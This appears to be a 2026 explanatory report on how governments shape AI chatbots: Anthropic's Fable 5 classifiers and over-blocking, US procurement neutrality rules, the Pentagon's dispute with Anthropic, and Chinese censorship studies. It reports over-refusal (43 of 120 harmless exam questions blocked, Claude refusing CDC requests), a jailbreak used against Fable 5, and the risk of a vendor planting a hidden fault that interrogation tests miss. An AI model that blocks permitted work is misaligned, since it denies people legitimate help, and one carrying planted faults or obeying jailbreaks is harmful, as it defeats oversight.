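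Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the administration's approach as volatile. Foreign hospitals and companies that had lost access to Fable 5 regained it on July 1, but had no assurance that they would keep it.

### More blocked questions for lawful users

Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier that Anthropic had worked with the government to train. The classifier blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of attempts, but Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier flagged a request, the user would see a notice and get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

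Such false alarms are partly deliberate. A harmless question about a software flaw can look almost the same as a dangerous one, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Very few people are planning attacks, so a wider safety margin mostly affects everyone else. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 of every million coding requests are harmful. A loose classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. A strict one catches 99 and wrongly blocks 2%, or about 20,000. The strict classifier therefore stops four more harmful requests but also blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones. That may be worth it if one of the four could help shut down a power grid, but the harmless requests come from programmers, students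 and the security staff who protect such systems.

Anthropic gave no figure for how much false alarms rose after the order, and much of its caution predated it. Before the order, an author using the name seconds0 gave Fable 5 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test is small and its author is anonymous, but Anthropic later confirmed the general pattern in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), writing that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

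For a few days after the launch, users could not see some of the safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology from that week. The company said that hiding the safeguards had let it launch sooner with fewer false alarms, but that this was "the wrong tradeoff". It promised to tell users every time a request went to another model. Without that notice, a student or scientist might mistake a weak answer for the best that Fable 5 could do.

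Anthropic has since relaxed the rules. In August, it cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85%, mainly to allow everyday questions about health and schoolwork. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. One company's founder had complained that these interruptions made his customers want to rely less on Claude.

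Anthropic says anyone may use the later Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. In June, Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to do this kind of work. The change supports Anthropic's view that the work was fairly safe, though the company had also had months to improve its other defences.

Lawful users still run into limits in December 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns people who do routine security work to expect frequent switches, even with the current Fable 5.2. Switched requests go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since released better Opus models. The classifiers also check files and web pages that the model reads, so a document can trigger a switch even when the user's question is innocent.

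Professionals can apply for programmes with looser rules on some models. This helps a security firm or a university laboratory more than a curious teenager, a journalist or a hobbyist, who may have no employer to vouch for them. Applicants must also tell the provider what they are researching, and the provider decides whether the research is legitimate.

### What Claude tells users about the order

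Anthropic later added a passage about the episode to the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) reproduced on August 9. The passage gives the dates of the launch, the suspension and the return, and instructs Claude to confirm them if asked. It also instructs Claude to treat the controls like any other current political topic, giving "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions". Claude is to refer people to Anthropic's statement for more detail and check for newer information when it can search the web.

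The passage is meant to stop Opus 5 from telling users that the suspension never happened, which it might otherwise do because its training data ends before the order. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so anyone can read and judge the instruction, whereas some of the sentences that shaped Grok's answers were not public.

Still, Anthropic was a party to this dispute and wrote the rules for how its chatbot discusses it. It did not tell Claude to defend the company, and an instruction to hold back opinions prevents the model from taking either side. But the passage names only Anthropic's statement as a source and omits Sacks's account and the questions from Congress. A user who wants the government's side may have to ask Claude to search for it.

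## US purchasing rules on political neutrality in AI

The US government can influence AI models by refusing to buy those that don't meet its conditions. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The White House's budget office gave agencies instructions for applying the order that December. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, drafted a contract clause in March 2026 and rewrote it in June. The final version took effect on October 19, with much milder neutrality terms than either draft.

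### How one customer can change a shared product

A government contract covers only what the government buys, so its effect on other users depends on how the provider meets the terms. The easiest way to meet them is to write a special system prompt for government customers, which costs almost nothing and does not change the chatbot for other users. xAI, for instance, already sold businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions used in its public chatbot.

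If officials object to something the model learned in training, a special prompt may not be enough. The provider would then have to change the weights, and either maintain a separate government model or give the revised model to everyone. A separate model needs its own testing, updates and chips. If the provider gave everyone the revised model to avoid that expense, a student asking about the minimum wage might get a different answer because of a government contract.

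In August and September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar or less per agency, presumably hoping for larger contracts later. The government's bargaining power therefore probably comes more from those possible contracts than from what it has paid for chatbots. A public rejection could also put off private customers.

Contract terms can affect developers that sell nothing directly to the government, because agencies often buy AI through resellers or from companies that build it into other software. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, note that GSA's June requirements covered the whole supply chain, including developers that might not be party to the main contract. A reseller would have to get promises from the developer or stop offering its model to the government.

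### The two principles

In the order, Trump complained about AI models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. One of his examples was a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Google's Gemini had done this in early 2024, and Google apologised and paused the feature. Trump called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most harmful ideologies in AI.

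Russell Vought, the director of the budget office, restated the order's two principles in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

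The exception allows much partisan text. A model may write a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage if an official asks for one, because the request prompted the judgment. A provider could also argue that the exception covers political instructions in a published system prompt that users can easily find. On that reading, the neutrality principle is mainly a rule against hidden slant. It would permit the published instructions that moved Grok to the right but not an unpublished instruction with the same effect.

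The word "intentionally" also narrows the ban on built-in judgments. Much of a model's political lean may be an unplanned result of training, so a developer could truthfully say it had not encoded such a lean on purpose. The model might still fail the broader requirement to be neutral.

### What vendors must disclose, and when they can lose a contract

Vought told agencies to ask every vendor for four things:

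- the policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, risks and test results;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Large providers publish most of this already. Agencies planning a sensitive use, such as a chatbot that talks to the public, may also request the system prompt, the kinds of answers that filters block, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. A reseller may also have to disclose filters or prompts that it added. Ordinary users can seldom inspect these layers. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

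Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. They must put neutrality terms in new contracts and, where practicable, add the terms to existing contracts before extending them. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The memo requires agencies to make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation they have identified. A single biased answer isn't grounds for termination. If an agency terminates a contract over an uncorrected violation, after giving the vendor a reasonable time to fix it, Trump's order also makes the vendor pay to remove the model.

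### Two drafts and a final clause

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went beyond neutrality. It required that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the company's discretionary policies, and it gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose. A provider would have had to supply any lawful analysis an agency requested, even if the provider's usage rules prohibited it. The law firm Baker Botts saw this as a general version of the demand behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. GSA specified that the ban on refusals did not require retraining, so companies would have had to comply by changing system prompts and filters.

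GSA dropped both the ban and the broad licence in June. However, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the agency also made the neutrality terms stricter. The March wording required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a system followed the principles, while the June wording required them to "ensure" it. A contractor that had done everything customary in the industry, but whose model still turned out to be slanted, could have met the March standard but would have breached the June one.

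In June, GSA also removed DEI as its example of a dogma and listed ways a contractor might embed partisan judgments. According to the law firm Venable (2026), these included training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts. The June draft therefore covered decisions that shape the model everyone uses. Neither the March draft nor the June wording that Venable quotes contains the exception in Trump's order for judgments that are readily accessible to the user, so a contractor that published a slanted system prompt might have complied with the order and still broken the contract.

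The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that many sellers cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. A reseller doesn't train the model and may know little about how the developer trained it. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections to the draft.

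GSA then backed down on most of the neutrality terms. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions.

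| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | In force since October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts to ensure" neutrality | "Ensure" neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to reveal them | The same, but GSA must explain the basis for any penalty | Kept, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
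| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's share of removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

With the cap, a contractor that loses a $2 million order for cause owes at most $500,000 towards removing the model.

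The wording of GSA's final clause could change again. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that it can put into force without completing the usual rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a formal rulemaking will follow. Trump's order and Vought's memo remain in force, and individual agencies must still address the two principles in their contracts.

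### Tests that the vendor cannot see

Under both drafts, GSA could test a model, as set up for government users, with its own automated questions and without warning. It could test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. GSA did not have to reveal the questions or the scoring under the March draft, but the June draft required it to give the contractor enough information to understand an accusation of bias and respond to it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) called this and the other new protections a likely "meaningful improvement" for contractors.

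A good reason to keep such a test secret is that a developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without changing the rest of its behaviour. OpenAI failed to catch GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 partly because of a similar overlap between training and testing.

But secrecy also hides decisions that can determine the result. As with Grok 4.3's answers on abortion, a model that mostly declines to take sides can look balanced if the testers count refusals as neutral, and slanted if they leave refusals out. A contractor that learns only that its model failed cannot tell whether to change its model's opinions or make it refuse less often. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks and allow time to fix problems.

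### Notice for the government

The June draft required contractors to give the government at least 30 days' notice of any planned material change, including replacing a model. OpenAI does not promise ChatGPT's users the same notice of changes to the chatbot's behaviour.

The clause now in force requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to let the government try a new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. They must also report, within seven days of identifying it, any material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies ask for similar terms.

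Zava also points out that the seven days run from the discovery of a change, so the report comes after the change has happened. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within five days, so a contractor in the same position could have reported the change after the withdrawal and still met the deadline. In a case like Claude Code's deleted reasoning, the seven days would not start until engineers had found the fault. If an outside developer retires the model, a contractor need only pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor.

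A federal agency would still have learned of some changes that the public had to discover for itself. Contractors send these reports to the government, so members of the public who use the same model may never hear about the changes.

### Pressure without a rule in Missouri

On July 9, 2025, two weeks before Trump's order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, announced letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' opinions of the president. Somebody had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and three put Trump last. Bailey argued that ranking him last could not be objective, since Trump had moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and had Jewish family members.

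Bailey treated the rankings as possible consumer fraud, suggesting that the companies might be misleading Missourians by presenting biased answers as fact. He demanded internal records about how they select or suppress information. But a ranking from best to worst is a matter of opinion, and the user had asked for one. The letter to Microsoft was especially odd because its chatbot, Copilot, had refused to rank the presidents.

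Missouri had no rule on how chatbots should rank presidents, and Bailey was not making a purchase. But answering a demand like his takes lawyers and staff time, and the cheapest way to avoid another is to stop the chatbot from ranking presidents. A company could do that for users everywhere with one line in a system prompt.

### Hidden slant and self-censorship

Supporters of the federal rules have a reasonable starting point. A benefits office that uses a chatbot to answer the public's questions should know whether the developer has told it to favour one party, which the office can't learn from reading a few answers. In the large experiment that Stanford described, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-wing lean in most models. Any customer may specify what it wants to buy, and a provider that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. The disclosures could also reveal slant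 in either direction, including slant that an owner had ordered.

Critics mostly object to the standard and to who applies it. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in asking GSA to remove the neutrality terms from the June draft. They argued that nobody had explained how to measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy", so the administration could declare almost any model non-compliant. The free-speech group FIRE warns that vague terms could lead companies to censor themselves.

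Companies could self-censor without any official asking them to. A company that doesn't know what the government will object to has a reason to be overcautious. If it is unsure whether an accurate answer about racial discrimination in housing would count as ideology, it has little to lose by avoiding the subject, but could lose a contract if it fails a test. It might then make its answers vaguer or refuse more questions, even where the government would not have objected.

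The final clause reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the shorter text left less opportunity for political abuse, but that an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor".

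The First Amendment probably restricts the government less as a customer than as a regulator. An agency can decide what its own chatbot tells the public, just as it decides what its leaflets say. It has less freedom to use a contract to control what a company tells everyone else. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups fighting HIV abroad to adopt a policy against prostitution to get federal money, because the rule governed their speech outside the federally funded work. By the same reasoning, a contract term that a provider can meet with a government-only system prompt should be easier to defend than one that requires the provider to retrain its public model.

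Bailey's letters are harder to defend because he threatened enforcement rather than offering to buy something. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress views they dislike. It is less clear how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbot was speech.

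### Whether the rules have changed any model

EPIC's coalition warned that developers might alter their models to suit an administration, but it gave no example of one that had. The timing of some company announcements suggests a possible link to Trump's order. In October 2025, three months after the order, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less political bias than its earlier models. In November, Anthropic published a test of Claude's even-handedness that used paired requests from opposite political viewpoints.

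These announcements are weak evidence that the rules had any effect. Meta had already said in April 2025 that leading models leaned left and that it was working to correct this in its own models. Musk's complaints, the change of president and customers' preferences gave companies reasons to act before there was a federal rule. Companies may also have influenced the rules, since Vought's memo, issued a month after Anthropic's test, gave paired political prompts as an example of how vendors could measure bias.

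A provider that changed its model to keep a federal contract would have little reason to announce it. Agencies can request disclosures that might reveal such a change, but these go to the requesting agency.

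## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who sets a model's limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop both prohibitions. When Anthropic refused, the government declared the company a risk to national security and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

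### "All lawful uses"

The two sides began negotiating in autumn 2025 over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but wanted assurances on the last two, and the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

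Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the limit on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for it and a mistake could be disastrous. Anthropic defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address".

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military needs it.

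Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days.

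### What a designation bars

Congress created supply-chain risk designations to keep compromised technology out of sensitive government systems. A typical threat is a foreign intelligence service hiding malicious code in a component. After a designation, the Pentagon can refuse to buy from the supplier and forbid its contractors to use the supplier's products in their work for it. It has no power over the contractors' other business, and the government later conceded that Hegseth's wider ban had no basis in the statute.

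Hegseth made the designation under two separate laws, so two courts ruled on it. His evidence was a four-page memo dated March 2 from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

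### What Anthropic can do to a delivered model

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Ordinary customers could reasonably worry about similar disruption, because Anthropic runs the public version of Claude and cut off all of Fable 5's users in one evening in June 2026.

Once Anthropic has delivered Claude Gov, the military version of its model, to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access the model, change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it, according to testimony by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector. The delivered model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it. The public version has safeguards that can intervene during a conversation, but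 Claude Gov only has a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. The two disputed limits were in the contract, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The government offered no evidence against this account and changed its argument. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates. By the summer, government lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build a fault into a future version.

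This second argument is harder to dismiss than the first. Lin noted that the government had not challenged Anthropic's evidence that the Pentagon's tests would catch such a fault. But tests that rely only on questioning a model can miss a planted fault, just as they can miss hidden loyalties. The argument's weakness is that any AI company could poison its next model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular.

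In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, emphasised how Anthropic trains Claude before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He quoted Amodei's description of training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

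Lin gave a much less alarming account of what seem to be some of the same events. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the public version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the military operation. Nothing showed that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

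The two sides' technical claims are compatible. Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude after delivering it, but it has already shaped what that copy will refuse, and a military analyst might discover a refusal that nobody wrote into the contract. Users of the public Claude face this problem too, and Anthropic can also change their version later. The Pentagon had three protections that the subscribers who lost GPT-4o lacked: a fixed copy, a chance to test each successor and control over when to switch.

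### Two courts, two results

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
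| What that person might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate, with no chance to respond beforehand | Adequate, with a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards |

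Both results can stand at once because they concern different laws and different actions. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin ruled against the order to all agencies and the ban on doing business with Anthropic.

The courts disagree more directly about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had not shown the Pentagon would have done the same to a company that refused its terms quietly. The two limits had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret clearance. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. At a hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not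 answer yes or no.

Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic would not accept the contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. The timing doesn't show which reason was the real one, since Amodei rejected the terms and criticised them in the same public statement. Lin's best evidence is what Trump, Hegseth and Michael wrote, and it is strongest for the government-wide order and the ban on contractors, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to stop using Claude.

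The definition of a supply-chain risk matters more for other companies. Lin read the 2010 law as covering covert acts such as hacking, and found that an open argument about a contract was not such an act. The 2018 Act is broader because the risk need not come from an adversary. Judge Karen Henderson's dissent concerned whether Anthropic met that definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats.

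CCIA, a technology industry trade group, also objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The leading AI companies all train their models to refuse some requests. If the Pentagon can label a company a supply-chain risk for doing so openly, it could do the same to any of them.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The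 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### Who should set the limits

The disagreement is about whether a supplier should be able to limit lawful military uses at all, and what the government may do to a supplier that insists on limits. No one in the dispute denies that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. Amodei offered to help it leave, and Lin wrote that it was free to choose another vendor.

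The case against Anthropic is that a private company should not decide how an elected government defends the country. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Having to make such a call during an attack would be a serious problem.

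This argument assumes that the law already forbids what it should, and that somebody will notice if the military breaks it. Much military and intelligence work is secret, so a promise to stay within the law depends heavily on how the government's own lawyers interpret it. Anthropic objected to surveillance on the grounds that the law had not caught up with AI, but Congress normally makes that kind of political judgment. Anthropic has a stronger case on autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer is well placed to know what its product can't do safely.

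The argument also assumes that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. A supplier has a veto only if the customer cannot buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said that he had many other vendors. The government's better point was that Claude might still reach the Pentagon inside a contractor's software after the Pentagon stopped buying it directly. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already seem to cover risky subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memo. The veto argument would be much stronger if every leading provider imposed the same limits, because the companies would then in effect be setting military policy together.

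The opposite view is that the government tried to capture Anthropic by threatening to ruin its business unless it changed its limits. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. This view holds only if the government meant to punish the company rather than protect its own systems, and the two courts disagree on that. As with the June order, it would not be political capture in the usual sense, because the dispute was not about Claude's political answers.

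The pressure would affect the public only if it also changed the models that everyone else uses, and there is little evidence that it did. The Pentagon had its own version of Claude, Anthropic did not give in, and neither court described any change to the public version. However, other companies may have drawn a lesson from the dispute. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. GSA also made a similar demand of civilian suppliers about a week after the designation, in its short-lived ban on refusals.

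## State censorship in Chinese chatbots, and its reach into foreign models

China's government writes political limits for chatbots into its regulations, and companies have to apply them before launch, whereas the US government has influenced AI companies mainly through contracts, export controls and threats. Users of a Chinese chatbot therefore usually have no earlier, uncensored version to compare it with. Researchers compare Chinese models with foreign ones, or one model's answers in different languages. These comparisons have also shown that American models' answers contain signs of state control over the media.

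### What the Chinese rules require

The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that, among other things, incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. These terms are vague enough that an accurate answer about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 could be judged to harm the nation's image.

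A provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Officials can inspect a service and ask where its training data came from. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

An April 2023 draft of the rules would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final version requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover most general chatbots. These providers must also file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, through its local offices. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects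 of political alignment* reports that 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed registration by November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), another 48 services followed in January and February 2026, and 72 more in March and April.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how a company should prepare its model under a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025. The company first takes a random sample from each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information". It then filters the remaining data. In later training, it can use labelled examples to make answers safer and a bank of test questions to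 check the model after each update. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks.

The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a company can't meet the standard just by putting a safety classifier in front of an uncensored model. It has to build the limits into the weights, and can then use classifiers to catch what remains. The standard also discourages excessive blocking. A model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to elicit illegal content.

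Baidu, DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft the standard. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

But the CAC does enforce the political limits. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the political scientists Pan and Xu describe a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" that ran from April to July 2025. The regulator said that during the campaign the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the technology company 360 got better at recognising and blocking politically sensitive text. Companies thus apply the limits in pre-training, post-training and classifiers. Pan and Xu also found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes responded to a sensitive question by ending the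 conversation and erasing it from the user's history.

China has since introduced content requirements and safety assessments for chatbots that offer users a continuing emotional relationship, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An earlier draft of the rules, described in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, would have required providers to train these chatbots on data consistent with core socialist values.

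The 2023 measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they do not require DeepSeek to censor its answers to someone in Brazil. But keeping a separate model for foreigners would cost more, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets the limits in its weights. Foreign developers can retrain such a model to remove the censorship, but they may not know they need to. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen model.

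### The gap between Chinese and foreign models

Pan and Xu measured the results of this system in a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Thirty of the questions were less sensitive, and the researchers confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about them.

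The researchers put the questions to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). They asked most models every question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

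The difference in accuracy was smaller. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong only about 8% of the time. Some of the errors looked like evasions. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A user who had never heard of Liu might believe this, while a refusal would at least suggest that information was missing.

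Censorship can also affect harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

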